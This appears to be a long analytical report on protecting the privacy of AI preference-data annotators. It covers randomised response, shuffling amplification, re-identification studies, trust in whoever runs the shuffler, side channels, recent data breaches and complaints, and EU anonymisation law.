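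### What research on private preference learning protects

Most of this research protects only the label. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses the term "label-private preference dataset" for data in which the preference has passed through a local randomiser but the prompt and answers have not. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* does the same. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* protects all of one person's labels together, but also treats the prompts and answers as public.

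Jiang and colleagues add the noise later, during training. For each comparison, their program calculates how strongly the model still favours the rejected answer, then replaces this number with one of two others, chosen with the same probabilities as in randomised response. The developer therefore holds the raw labels, and annotators have to trust it. The program first shuffles the dataset, as is usual in training, but the privacy proof holds for any order and doesn't use the shuffle to get a stronger guarantee.

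Statisticians who rank items from pairwise comparisons often protect more than the outcome. *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Cai, Chakraborty and Wang, 2025) defines edge differential privacy, which covers a single comparison, including which two items were compared, and individual differential privacy, which covers everything one person contributed. One of its examples is a survey of 98 students who compared extreme statements about immigrants and might well want the wider protection. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (Xia and Gu, 2026) applies edge privacy to rankings of language models, so that the published scores hide both the result of a comparison and whether it took place. This deals with the problem of Ana's item, but only because a trusted analyst sees all the comparisons and publishes nothing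 except noisy scores, whereas a shuffler passes on the individual rows.

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, protect the prompt, the answers and the label together. They criticise earlier methods for covering prompts or labels "but not both". Their program groups the private comparisons into clusters and trains a noisy reward model on each. It then uses these models to choose between new answers to public prompts. The developer can share the synthetic dataset, which contains no annotator's own text, but again someone has to hold the original data.

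Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, come closest to relying on anonymity. They train models on answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, after combining the answers to each question into one label. Their guarantee covers one label at a time. To cover a respondent who answered n questions, they multiply ε by n, so an ε of 1 becomes 94 for the 94 questions they used. They suggest that the gap between the two guarantees is smaller in practice because the records no longer contain respondents' identities. Shuffling rests on the same intuition, but they prove no amplification theorem. The existing theorems would not apply, because the paper's randomised response acts on the combined label, after respondents' true answers have reached the people who process them.

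None of these definitions includes a shuffler, and under some of them adding one would not improve privacy. In *DP-Dueling*, Saha and Asi (2024) study a program that learns by asking users to compare pairs of options, and they use differential privacy with δ = 0. Shuffling cannot improve the guarantee of randomised response under that definition, because the guarantee must also cover unanimous outcomes like the one in the five-person example, however rare they become in a larger group.

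Shuffling is better established in related problems where people supply numerical rewards instead of comparisons. *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling for Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) applies it to programs that choose an action for each user and learn from the reward. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Shuffle Differential Privacy* (2024), each user's data pass through a randomiser on the user's side before reaching the shuffler. This randomiser receives everything the user contributes, whereas in most work on preference labels it receives a single bit and the rest of the record bypasses it.

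## What changes when one annotator gives many labels

The limits on central ε and on re-identification assume that each person sends one message, but the median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. Suppose all 3,603 annotators give 67 yes/no labels each, and their devices apply randomised response at ε₀ = 1 to every label. The protection from shuffling then depends mainly on whether a reader can tell which labels came from the same person.

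### Labels linked by a pseudonym

If a pseudonym links a person's labels, the shuffler moves all 67 together as a single message. One person can be up to e times as likely as another to give a particular label, and these factors multiply across the bundle. The bundle's local parameter is the sum of its labels' parameters, which is 67.

Shuffling can't add much privacy when the parameter is this large. With 3,603 people and δ = 10⁻⁶, the theorem of Feldman and colleagues covers bundles of one or two labels, but bundles of three would require 4,663 people.

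Su and colleagues' limit on the probability of finding a person's message becomes e^(kε₀)/n for a bundle of k labels. It is 0.83 for eight labels and 2.25 for nine. Since no probability exceeds 1, the limit is uninformative from the ninth label on. The more exact version of their limit never exceeds 1, but it reaches 0.99 at twelve labels.

| Linked labels | Simple limit | More exact limit | Success of the best attacker in an evenly split group |
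|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075% | 0.075% | 0.04% |
| 8 | 83% | 58% | 0.6% |
| 9 | none | 81% | 0.8% |
| 12 | none | 99% | 2% |
| 67 | none | 100% | 60% |

These are worst-case limits, so one near 100% does not mean that an attacker will succeed. The last column assumes that the attacker knows all of the target's true answers, and that everyone else's answers are independent and evenly split. The best guess is then the bundle that agrees with the most of the target's answers. With nine labels it is right less than 1% of the time. (If everyone else held the opposite view on all nine questions, it would be right 22% of the time.)

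With 67 labels, the target's bundle matches their true answers on about 49 questions. Another annotator's bundle matches them on about 34, and the closest of the other 3,602 bundles typically matches on 47 or 48. The attacker therefore finds the target's bundle 60% of the time, even though every label in it is noisy.

Linking also weakens the protection of the answers themselves, because several items may touch on the same attitude. If nine items all ask in effect whether someone favours more immigration, the majority of that person's nine noisy labels is right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for one label. A device that answers the same question repeatedly can prevent this by reusing one noisy answer. This is harder with nine differently worded items, because the device would have to detect that they concern the same attitude.

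### How many raw labels single a person out

Without noise, far fewer labels are enough. Twelve yes/no answers can form 2¹² = 4,096 different patterns, so in principle the answers to twelve shared questions could distinguish all 3,603 annotators, but only if no two people gave the same twelve answers. If answers are independent and evenly split, only 41% of people will have a unique pattern. An attacker who knows a person's twelve answers would pick the right bundle about two-thirds of the time. With nineteen questions, 99% of people would have a unique pattern.

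Real answers distinguish people less well. A question that splits people 90 to 10 carries less than half the information of an evenly split one, so matching twelve even questions would take about 25 such questions. Answers are also correlated, since someone's view on one political question helps predict their view on the next. And the attacker has to learn the person's answers somewhere, perhaps from a conversation in which the person answered differently than in the file.

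The items an annotator rated can identify their bundle even when the answers do not. In Community Alignment, each prepared prompt has about eleven annotators, and an average annotator saw about 17 of the 1,146 prompts in their language. Suppose someone knows two prepared prompts that a colleague rated. If prompts were assigned at random, on average only 0.14 other people would have rated both. Knowing the two prompts would therefore usually be enough to find the colleague's pseudonym and all the other labels under it.

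### Separate shuffles for separate questions

*Prochlo*, the 2017 paper that proposed the architecture behind the shuffled model, notes that a user's set of film ratings may be unique, and suggests breaking such data into fragments before sending it. In *Encode, Shuffle, Analyze Privacy Revisited* (2020), Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues have a device report different facts about a person in separate messages that nobody can link, and find that this greatly improves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Their results also show that privacy can depend heavily on anonymity. They mapped smartphone locations in New York from anonymous, randomised reports at a central ε of 0.5, but the local parameter was about 12, which leaves people with little protection if the shuffler fails.

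For preference labels, this design would drop the pseudonyms. All 3,603 annotators would answer the same 67 questions, with fresh noise added to each answer, and the shuffler would permute the answers to each question separately.

The direct calculation for one question extends to 67. One person's answer moves the total for a question by 0.0174 standard deviations. Because the noise is independent across questions, the shifts combine as a square root:

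0.0174 × √67 = 0.142.

Putting 0.142 into the same formula for two bell curves, with δ = 10⁻⁶, gives a total ε of about 0.58. An observer who at first thought two opposite sets of 67 answers were equally likely could become at most 64% sure of the right one, except in the rare failures that δ allows.

Adding up the closed-form bounds gives a very different result. The theorem's ε of 0.336 per question adds up to 22.5 for 67 questions, and the failure probabilities add up to 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. Keeping the total failure probability at 10⁻⁶ raises the total ε to 24.9. Even an ε of 22.5 is too large to be a useful guarantee, because it would allow one person's answers to make an outcome six billion times as likely.

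Part of the gap comes from the formula, which is already more than five times too high for one question. But even the more accurate 0.06 per question adds up to about 4. Adding the values means assuming that the most revealing outcome occurs on every question at once, while in practice a revealing total on one question is usually offset by a misleading one on another.

*Fixed-Composition Shuffle Asymptotics in the Full-Support Gaussian Regime* (Shvets, 2026) gives the shift for a large group of n people as √(I/n), where I measures how well one message distinguishes between two inputs. For a yes/no answer at ε₀ = 1, I is 1.09. If 67 such answers are shuffled separately, their I values add up to 73. If they stay linked in one bundle, the values of 1 + I are multiplied together, and I for the bundle reaches about 2.5 × 10²¹ in the least favourable crowd. The linked design would then need more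 than 10²³ people to match the protection that separate shuffles give to 3,603.

Shvets also warns that such an approximation does not prove a privacy guarantee for a group of a given size. Organisers could use 0.58 for planning, but they would need an exact calculation or a proven upper bound before promising it to annotators.

None of the projects described above collected labels this way. Organisers received raw labels under a code, and most items had too few annotators for shuffling to add much privacy.

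If 3,603 people all answered the same 67 questions, they would produce 241,401 labels, close to the 233,319 in Community Alignment. But those labels would cover 67 items instead of more than 170,000, so a developer who wants a reward model to judge answers on many subjects would learn much less from them.

Researchers would also lose the links between labels that they need to study disagreement and to train personalised reward models, such as those in *One Adapts to Any* (2026). *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) recommends keeping persistent anonymised identifiers wherever possible.

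### Clues that join separated records

If the messages contain only noisy labels, the guarantee of 0.58 holds even against a reader who tries to join them. Records become easier to join when they contain something the randomiser did not cover.

Community Alignment has an average of 2.6 comparisons per conversation, and a developer training on a later turn usually needs the earlier turns as context. Rows from the same conversation would therefore repeat the same text, and anyone could match them even after the codes were removed. They could sort the median annotator's 67 comparisons into about 26 groups this way without looking at writing style.

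Subject matter can connect the groups, and so can timing. Someone who asks about a rare illness in March and about its treatment in April has probably left two related records. The first paper on amplification, *Amplification by Shuffling* (2018), analyses people who report repeatedly, but it assumes a fixed population in which nearly everyone reports each time, and leaves out what timing and network traffic reveal. It acknowledges that both matter, since a private event may trigger a report. A shuffler that forwards each sitting's labels together, or keeps their times, would undo much of the separation.

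### From film ratings to language models

Narayanan and Shmatikov's study of the Netflix Prize data from 2006 is the classic demonstration that tastes can identify people. Netflix had released customers' film ratings without names. As Lermen and colleagues recount, the two researchers matched some of these records to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of preferences. The researchers compared ratings statistically and made no match when no candidate clearly stood out. Netflix's data kept each customer's ratings together, so the study is more informative about pseudonyms than about separated ratings.

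Lermen and colleagues built a modern version from Reddit discussions. They took 9,781 people who had posted both in the largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and used a language model to turn the posts into short film reviews. They then tried to match each person's reviews in the large forum to that person's reviews elsewhere. At a setting where 90% of the proposed matches were right, they identified 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Because people are easier to identify when more of their opinions can be matched, breaking up each annotator's bundle of labels helps.

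In another experiment, they split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two parts a year apart and hid the later parts among 10,000 candidates. Their method linked about a third of the users with 99% precision, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found almost none. These histories could run to hundreds of comments, far more than a typical annotator writes.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested shorter texts in a setting close to shuffled preference data. They studied services that forward people's prompts to a chatbot company after removing names and network addresses, so that the company sees only the text. Their data came from two public collections of real conversations:

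| | WildChat (general chatbot use) | SWE-Chat (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 25,357 | 146 |
| Conversations | 172,509 | 3,989 |
| Median length of a user's text | 45 words | 58 words |
| Known users with at least one conversation correctly linked | up to about 10% | about 50–75% |
| The same by random guessing | at most 1% | at most 5% |

The attacker had older conversations with known authors and tried to match the newest quarter to them. The success rates are for an attacker who may wrongly accept 10% of the users who were not in the older data. A person counts as re-identified if the attacker links a single conversation, so most of that person's conversations may remain unlinked. The programming result is based on only about 30 known users, and many probably kept working on the same project, which makes their conversations easier to match. A longer gap between the old and new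 conversations lowered the success rates.

Pham and colleagues also grouped anonymous conversations by author without naming anyone, as a reader of an unlinked preference file would need to do. They scored the groups from 0 to 1, with higher scores when each group contained only one author's conversations and all of them. Their methods reached about 0.45 to 0.6 for programming and 0.4 to 0.5 for general chats, while simple baselines, such as random groups, scored 0.1 to 0.3. Groups reconstructed from a preference file would therefore contain many mistakes, but a reader who recognised one row could learn something from the other rows in its group. Tools that rewrote the text in a uniform style or removed identifying details made little difference to how many authors an attacker could name.

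Attackers identify authors more accurately when they know that the author is on a list. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) took 20 opening prompts, with a median length of 98 characters, from each of 1,034 frequent WildChat users. Given a new prompt, its best method ranked the right author first 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. Word choice was the strongest clue. Rewriting every prompt with a paraphrasing model cut the figure to 42.9%, still far above chance.

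Deciding whether the author was on the list at all was much harder. At the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections were equally common, the method's error rate was 42%, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. An employer who knows exactly who worked on a project therefore has a much easier time identifying an annotator than an outsider does. Unlike Pham and colleagues, the researchers also did not remove near-duplicate prompts, so some of the 64.2% may come from people who reused a template.

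### Naming the people behind released interviews

Grouping a person's records does not name the person, but released interviews show that the text can lead to a name. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about work and AI in December 2025 after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work. Li used language models with web search to match six of those 24 to particular publications, for less than 50 cents and in about four minutes per interview. Some of the publications were theses with a single author.

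Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been told not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". As in Community Alignment, participants' anonymity depended on their judging correctly what could identify them.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They could not tell how many people they had missed, because nobody outside Anthropic knows the true identities. They therefore generated 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people. Their five strongest configurations identified the right person in 47% to 48% of these.

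The higher figure is partly due to the choice of subjects, who had all introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. The interviews drew on those pages. Most annotators have a smaller public profile. But masking the names of people, organisations and places gave little protection. In a sample of interviews that the models could identify, at least one model still succeeded on 85.3% after masking.

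### Whether rating habits are enough

Annotators' explanations contain habits of judgment as well as of style. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* studied four annotators who labelled the same pairs of sentences and explained each decision. Given one label with its explanation, a program identified the annotator 57.3% of the time, against 25% by chance. Given an average over 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. The researchers first had to reduce the influence of the item's content, which otherwise obscured personal habits.

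Forming those groups of 50 required codes that showed which annotations came from the same annotator. Without the codes, a reader starts with single annotations, which are weaker evidence, and has thousands of candidates to consider instead of four. The study's models that imitate annotators show that such habits are consistent enough for a model to learn, but training those models also required annotations linked by annotator.

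A bare choice between two answers contains much less identifying information. *EXACT* (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of ten PRISM participants, using about twenty of that person's choices. The models predicted the participants' other choices correctly only about 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the underlying language model. If twenty of a person's labels barely help to predict another, a single label is poor evidence of who gave it. However, ten people is a small sample, and a better model might predict their choices more accurately.

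Slider scores reveal more about an annotator than choices do, because some people use the whole scale and others stay near the top. *PEBS* (2026) fits a separate correction to the scores of each of 1,394 PRISM participants, with at least six scores per person. Adjusting for generous or severe raters makes scores more useful for training, but the same habits could help a reader group unlinked scores by likely author. Reducing the scores to choices before release would remove much of this clue, but not any clues in the prompts that participants wrote.

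### Why multi-message protocols do not solve the problem

In "multi-message" shuffling protocols, each person breaks one fact into pieces and sends them as several messages at once, so that an analyser can compute a total more accurately. These protocols are not designed for annotators who give many labels.

*Private Summation in the Multi-Message Shuffle Model* (Balle, Bell and colleagues, 2020) improves the analysis of an older protocol for sums, in which each annotator's device splits its value into random pieces. Suppose an annotator contributes a 1, meaning yes, and all sums are reduced to their remainder after division by 100. The device might send 37, 85 and 79, which add up to 201 and so leave a remainder of 1. Any two of the three numbers are random on their own. After the shuffler mixes everyone's pieces, the analyser can add them up to recover the total. If each person sends enough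 pieces, the analyser learns almost nothing else.

Each device also adds a little noise to its number first, so that the total itself is differentially private. For 64-bit numbers and a strict standard of secrecy, 1,000 people must send 29 pieces each. A million people need only 15 each, because a larger crowd hides the pieces better. As in the central model, the error in the total does not grow with the number of people.

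*On the Power of Multiple Anonymous Messages* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar improvement for counting how many people hold each of many possible values. With one message per person, the error must grow roughly with the fourth root of the number of people when there are enough possible values. With several messages per person, it grows only with powers of logarithms. For 3,603 people, ignoring constants and logarithms, the scale of the error is about 60 in the local model, 8 with one shuffled message per person and 1 with several.

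Such a protocol could tell a developer how many annotators preferred answer B on each of a fixed list of items, which is enough to train a reward model. The pieces would be safe to publish, because none of them means anything alone. In the older protocol, however, a single dishonest participant can shift the total by any amount, which matters if someone wants to push a model towards a particular view.

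The method does not work for a table of preference records, because each row has to remain readable. A row contains a prompt, two answers and a comment, and sending 67 such rows through a shuffler leaves the contents of each one visible. Splitting the text into random pieces would protect it, but the analyser could then recover only a meaningless sum over everyone's texts. Counting the texts also fails. Only one person wrote the sentence about teaching newly arrived children, so its count is 1, and a private protocol has to add enough noise that nobody can tell a count of 1 from a count of 0.

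## Who can still connect a shuffled label to its author

The calculations so far assume that the shuffler keeps the order of the messages secret and that nobody has another record of who sent what. Both assumptions are hard to satisfy in a labelling project because a company has to check the annotators' work and pay them.

### What a shuffler has to do

*Prochlo* describes a system that engineers at Google designed to learn how people use software without learning what any one person does. An app on each device encrypts a report in two layers. The shuffler receives the report with its sender's identity but can open only the outer layer, so it can't read the contents. The analyser can open only the inner layer, which lets it read the contents without access to the sender's identity.

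After opening the outer layer, the shuffler deletes the arrival time, the sender's network address and any other routing information. It holds the reports for perhaps a day, until it has a large batch, and forwards them in random order. If it forwarded each report immediately, someone watching the network could match incoming and outgoing reports.

The shuffler also discards rare reports. The app assigns each report to a group, and the shuffler drops any group with fewer than, say, ten reports. In preference data, a group would naturally be all the labels on one item. A threshold of ten would remove all of PRISM and up to 89% of the comparisons in Community Alignment.

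For text that few people would write, the app can use encryption that the analyser can undo only after enough people have sent the same text. The sentence about teaching newly arrived children would then stay unreadable, which would protect its author but prevent the developer from using the comment.

Finally, the shuffler must not share what it knows with the analyser. On its own, the shuffler can see when, how often and from which address each annotator reports. If it works with the analyser, the two can see who sent which report, as if there were no shuffler. Annotators are then protected only by the noise that their devices added, if any.

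### Who could run the shuffler

*Prochlo* suggests giving the shuffling to a trusted outside organisation, splitting it among several parties, or using secure hardware. A labelling project could also leave it to one of the companies already involved.

| Who runs the shuffler | Who could still connect a label to its author |
|---|---|
| The AI developer | the developer |
| The labelling company | the company, if it can also read the labels |
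| An outside organisation | nobody acting alone, if the app encrypts labels before anyone else sees them |
| Several organisations in turn | nobody, unless all of them collude |
| Secure hardware at the developer | nobody, if the chip and its program work as promised |

The labelling company is the obvious candidate to shuffle the labels because it already stands between the annotators and the developer. If it removes the codes and permutes the rows before delivery, the developer can't simply look up who gave a label. But the company doesn't meet the requirement that the shuffler read nothing. For Community Alignment, its managers graded annotators' written reasons. A labelling company may also supply the software that annotators work in, so it could read labels before encryption.

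The shuffler may also not be independent of the developer. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta is a customer of Scale AI and bought 49% of the company in June 2025. An annotator who wanted a shuffler with no ties to the developer would therefore have reason to choose another company, although the stake is not evidence that Meta and Scale AI share workers' records.

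If several organisations shuffle the labels in turn, one honest member is enough to hide who wrote each label, provided that every member permutes the whole list. Some designs reduce the computation by having each party permute only part of it. In *Beyond Anonymity Sets*, Cinal, Sobolewski and colleagues (2026) studied one such design that developers had proposed for the Ethereum blockchain. They assumed that an attacker could control some of the shufflers and follow selected entries through the process, and found that security required stricter settings than the proposal used. A labelling project with a few thousand messages could probably have every party permute the whole list.

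Secure hardware would let the developer host the shuffler without being able to look inside it. The chip proves to each annotator's app which program it is running, and the app sends labels only if it recognises the program. The Intel chips that *Prochlo* used in 2017 had 92 MB of private memory, too little to hold the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment along with their prompts and answers. The program therefore has to load encrypted records in small portions, mix them, encrypt them again with a new key and repeat. It must do this in a pattern that reveals nothing about the final order to an onlooker.

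### Clues in the network traffic

Even an honest shuffler can't hide that a device sent something. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Attacks and New Principles in the Shuffle Model of Differential Privacy*, calculated how much an attacker gains from knowing when a person sent messages, how many they sent and how long the messages were. Someone monitoring a wireless network can often infer these things even when the messages are encrypted, and a curious shuffler sees them almost exactly. In the paper's examples, knowing the timing or the length raised the target's ε by 200% to 4,100%.

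In one example, an analyser questions 10,000 people one at a time, in a secret random order. With shuffling, a local ε₀ of 2.81 is enough for a central ε of 0.2. But an attacker who sees when the target's device responds can identify the target's message, which is true with probability 94.3%. The attacker learns this much because the designers relied on the shuffler and let the devices add little noise. Without a shuffler, each device could report the truth only 55% of the time to reach an ε of 0.2.

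In another example, 60,000 people's devices help train a model, and each round uses a random 1,000 of them with ε₀ = 2. A round's central ε is 0.0064 against an attacker who doesn't know who took part, but 0.27, about 42 times as large, against one who knows that the target did.

Timing could similarly weaken anonymity in a labelling project. When the organisers assign items at random and in secret, everyone's messages help to hide Ana's. But if the platform opens different items at different hours, someone who sees when Ana's device sends its message may learn which item she rated. Her label is then hidden only among the labels of the few people who rated the same item.

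Length matters most for messages that contain text. Suppose Ana's encrypted message is long enough to hold a comment of about 1,200 characters, and the shuffled file has only one comment of that length. An observer can then find her row without knowing her writing style.

In some multi-message protocols, the number of messages a device sends can reveal its answer. In one that Wang and colleagues examined, a device sends a message if its answer is "yes", and every device occasionally sends extra messages as noise. With 10,000 people and a central ε of 1, the noise is so rare that at least 95% of the time a device sends no message for a "no" and exactly one for a "yes". A protocol in which every device sends the same number of messages avoids this weakness.

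Wang and colleagues recommend padding all messages to the same length, asking as many questions as possible at once, and sending dummy messages. A labelling app could follow this advice by storing the day's labels and sending them at a fixed hour, with the same number of equally long messages from each annotator. Reviewers would then not notice careless work until the next day.

### The files that remain

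Shuffling a release doesn't change the labelling company's own records. Even if an independent shuffler handled the labels perfectly, the company would still have its payroll and assignment log, and often the original table of labels.

The breach at Mercor shows how outsiders can reach such files. According to Mercor's notice to the experts who work for it, dated 25 June 2026, an intruder put malware into certain versions of LiteLLM, a widely used software tool. The malware gave the intruder access to some of Mercor's systems for a week in March. Mercor emailed its experts about the investigation in early April, but the notice about their stolen data came nearly three months after the intrusion.

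The copy of the notice on the Massachusetts government's website has a blank where the letter would name the data the intruder downloaded, so it is unclear from this copy whether the data included identity documents, payment details or records of anyone's labels. Mercor offered those affected two years of free credit monitoring and help with restoring their identity. These services are useful against fraud, but they would not help an expert whose judgments had leaked to a client or an employer.

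Nolan reported that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The group published samples that appeared to contain workplace messages and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims, and its notice does not mention them. If the videos are genuine, viewers could identify the contractors by face or voice, even if Mercor or its customers had shuffled the dataset.

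### The complaints about Outlier

The complaints against Scale AI concern information the company allegedly collects while people work. noyb filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands on 27 October 2026, each on behalf of an individual worker on Outlier. Rijo explains that no single regulator takes the lead because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU.

According to the complaints, Outlier's workers had to pass repeated face checks by the verification firm Persona, and Scale AI did not answer requests for copies of their data. Outlier's pages also allegedly contained trackers from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. A lawyer at noyb asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" If a tracker did reveal the task, that company would have part of the assignment log, which is enough to narrow down a label's author.

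Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) summarises further details from Reuters. The complaints describe up to 19 trackers and recordings of keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris-based collective, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole session. If so, the video could show which answer a worker chose. A local randomiser would not prevent this, because the recording captures the choice before the device adds noise.

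Scale AI's documents describe a separate monitoring tool. Popular AI cites a notice of 19 August 2026, under which the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute on monitored projects and sometimes records video. Scale AI deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and may keep video for 90 days. Reading and comparing two long answers can easily take more than a minute, so some screenshots probably show a label as the worker enters it. Workers may refuse monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on the projects that require it.

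Scale AI told The Register that the claims in the complaints were unfounded and inaccurate, according to Rijo. Popular AI reports that the company told Reuters the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and ensure that workers are paid correctly. The company also said that workers turn on the screen recording themselves and that it does not sell their personal data. As of 3 November 2026, regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

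### When feedback is anonymous under EU law

The complaints rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous information, as the law firm SKW Schwarz explains in *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026). While labels are personal data, annotators can ask for a copy of them, as the Outlier workers did. If the labels are anonymous, whoever holds them can keep and share them without the GDPR's duties, and could not tell which ones to give to an annotator who asked.

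Deleting names does not by itself make data anonymous. Under the preamble to the GDPR, organisations should consider every means that they or anyone else would be reasonably likely to use to identify a person, taking into account the cost, the time and the technology available. A labelling company that can look up an annotator's code in its payroll has such a means. A reader of a public file may have one too if the file contains long comments. Cost would rarely stop anyone with a reason to look, since Lermen and colleagues used a language model to identify forum users for one to four dollars each.

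It is harder to decide whether the developer has such means. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called EDPS v SRB, deals with a similar situation. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that handles failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español for comments. It replaced their names with random codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes back to people, as datenschutz notizen explains in *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive the comments.

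The Court decided three points that matter for annotators:

- A personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it, so nobody needs to examine its content or effects to show that it relates to them.
- Coded data are not personal data for everyone in every case. If the codes really prevent a recipient from identifying the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when the organisation collects them. It does not matter whether the recipient could later identify anyone.

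The Court then sent the case back to the lower court. The Court was applying a regulation for EU institutions, but its judgment also matters for private companies because the GDPR defines personal data identically, as the law firm Baker Botts points out in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

A preference label that expresses the annotator's own view, like those in PRISM, fits the Court's description of an opinion. This is less clear for labels made by applying a client's guidelines, because both sides in EDPS v SRB accepted that the comments in that case were personal views. If labels count as opinions, a labelling company holds personal data as long as it can connect them with its workers. The developer that buys the labels might hold anonymous data, but only if it has no realistic way to find out who the workers are. A contractual right to ask for the name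 behind a code would count against anonymity, as would comments that the developer could search for online. Whether or not the data is anonymous to the developer, the company that collected the labels would have to tell workers in advance that the developer would receive them.

### Draft guidance and a proposed change

Regulators have started to apply the judgment. On 7 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. Once final, the guidelines will replace an opinion from 2014, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation closed on 30 October.

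Under the 2014 opinion, the criteria were whether anyone could single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. The draft also has three criteria, and data that pass all three are safely anonymous, according to its executive summary as reproduced on the Italian site Certifico. If the data fail one, the organisation must investigate further, in particular whether isolated records would let someone single out a person. The weight given to an attack depends on its accuracy, and especially on whether the result is reliable enough for someone to treat the person differently.

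A file can also lose its anonymity without any change to its contents. In *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), the law firm Van Bael & Bellis stresses that organisations should reassess anonymised data periodically, because AI keeps making re-identification easier. This is a problem for anyone who publishes annotators' comments, because they can't recall copies that readers have already downloaded.

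The GDPR may also change, because the proposed Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules, would amend it along with other laws. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the current definition of personal data and to add standards for pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). They still had to negotiate the final text with the other EU institutions.

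### A privacy bound as legal evidence

A small central ε limits how much one person's message can change the shuffled output, but it does not make a file legally anonymous. The legal test is whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify a person, and the GDPR sets no value of ε that would satisfy this test.

Suppose 3,603 annotators answer one question at ε₀ = 1, and an independent shuffler releases only their noisy answers. Even the best attacker would correctly pick out a given person's message at most 1 time in 1,325. An observer who began with no idea of that person's answer could become at most about 51.5% sure of it, apart from the rare failures that δ allows. The organisers could give a regulator both bounds as good evidence that singling people out is impractical and that any inference from a person's own message is unreliable. Neither bound depends on the attacker's tools, so both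 would still hold if language models improved.

To show that the assumptions hold, the organisers would also have to document how the devices add noise, who ran the shuffler and what an observer could learn from the traffic. A screen recording of the annotators' true choices would not weaken the 1 in 1,325 limit, which already allows for an attacker who knows those choices, but its holder would have to treat the recording itself as personal data.

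Data may be anonymous in law without a guaranteed limit on what an informed adversary can learn from it. If a project publishes only the fact that 31 of its 50 annotators chose B, an adversary who knows 49 of the answers can work out the last one by subtraction. But a regulator could still accept the total as anonymous if no reader is reasonably likely to know those 49 answers.

A small ε also doesn't rule out every inference that might concern a regulator. As with the unanimous vote, a reader who learns that nearly all of the 3,603 annotators prefer B can infer that a colleague who took part probably prefers B too. That inference could be a problem under the draft guidelines if it were reliable enough for an employer to treat the colleague differently.

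## What noise and unlinking cost, and what else protects annotators

Shuffling protects annotators best when their devices add noise and nobody can connect their records. However, the noise makes the labels less accurate, and unlinking the records means the developer loses everything that annotator codes make possible.

### How many more labels noise requires

At ε₀ = 1, randomised response reverses 27% of labels. Suppose a developer surveys n randomly chosen people to estimate what share of a large population prefers answer B. As before, the developer corrects for the noise by subtracting 0.269 from the observed share of "B" messages and dividing by 0.462. The division also multiplies any chance error by 1/0.462 = 2.16.

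If the population is evenly split, about half of the n messages will be "B" with or without noise, so the observed share has a standard error of 0.5/√n in both cases. Correcting for the noise multiplies this error by 2.16. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so matching the accuracy of a raw vote takes 2.16² = 4.7 times as many. For a standard error of one percentage point, the developer needs 2,500 raw labels or about 11,700 noisy ones.

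For any ε₀, the multiplier for an even split is

((e^ε₀ + 1) / (e^ε₀ − 1))².

It is higher for a lopsided vote, because raw labels then vary little and most of the error comes from the noise.

| ε₀ | Labels reversed | Labels needed, 50–50 vote | Labels needed, 90–10 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 17 times as many | 45 times |
| 1 | 27% | 4.7 times | 11 times |
| 2 | 12% | 1.7 times | 3 times |
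| 4 | 2% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

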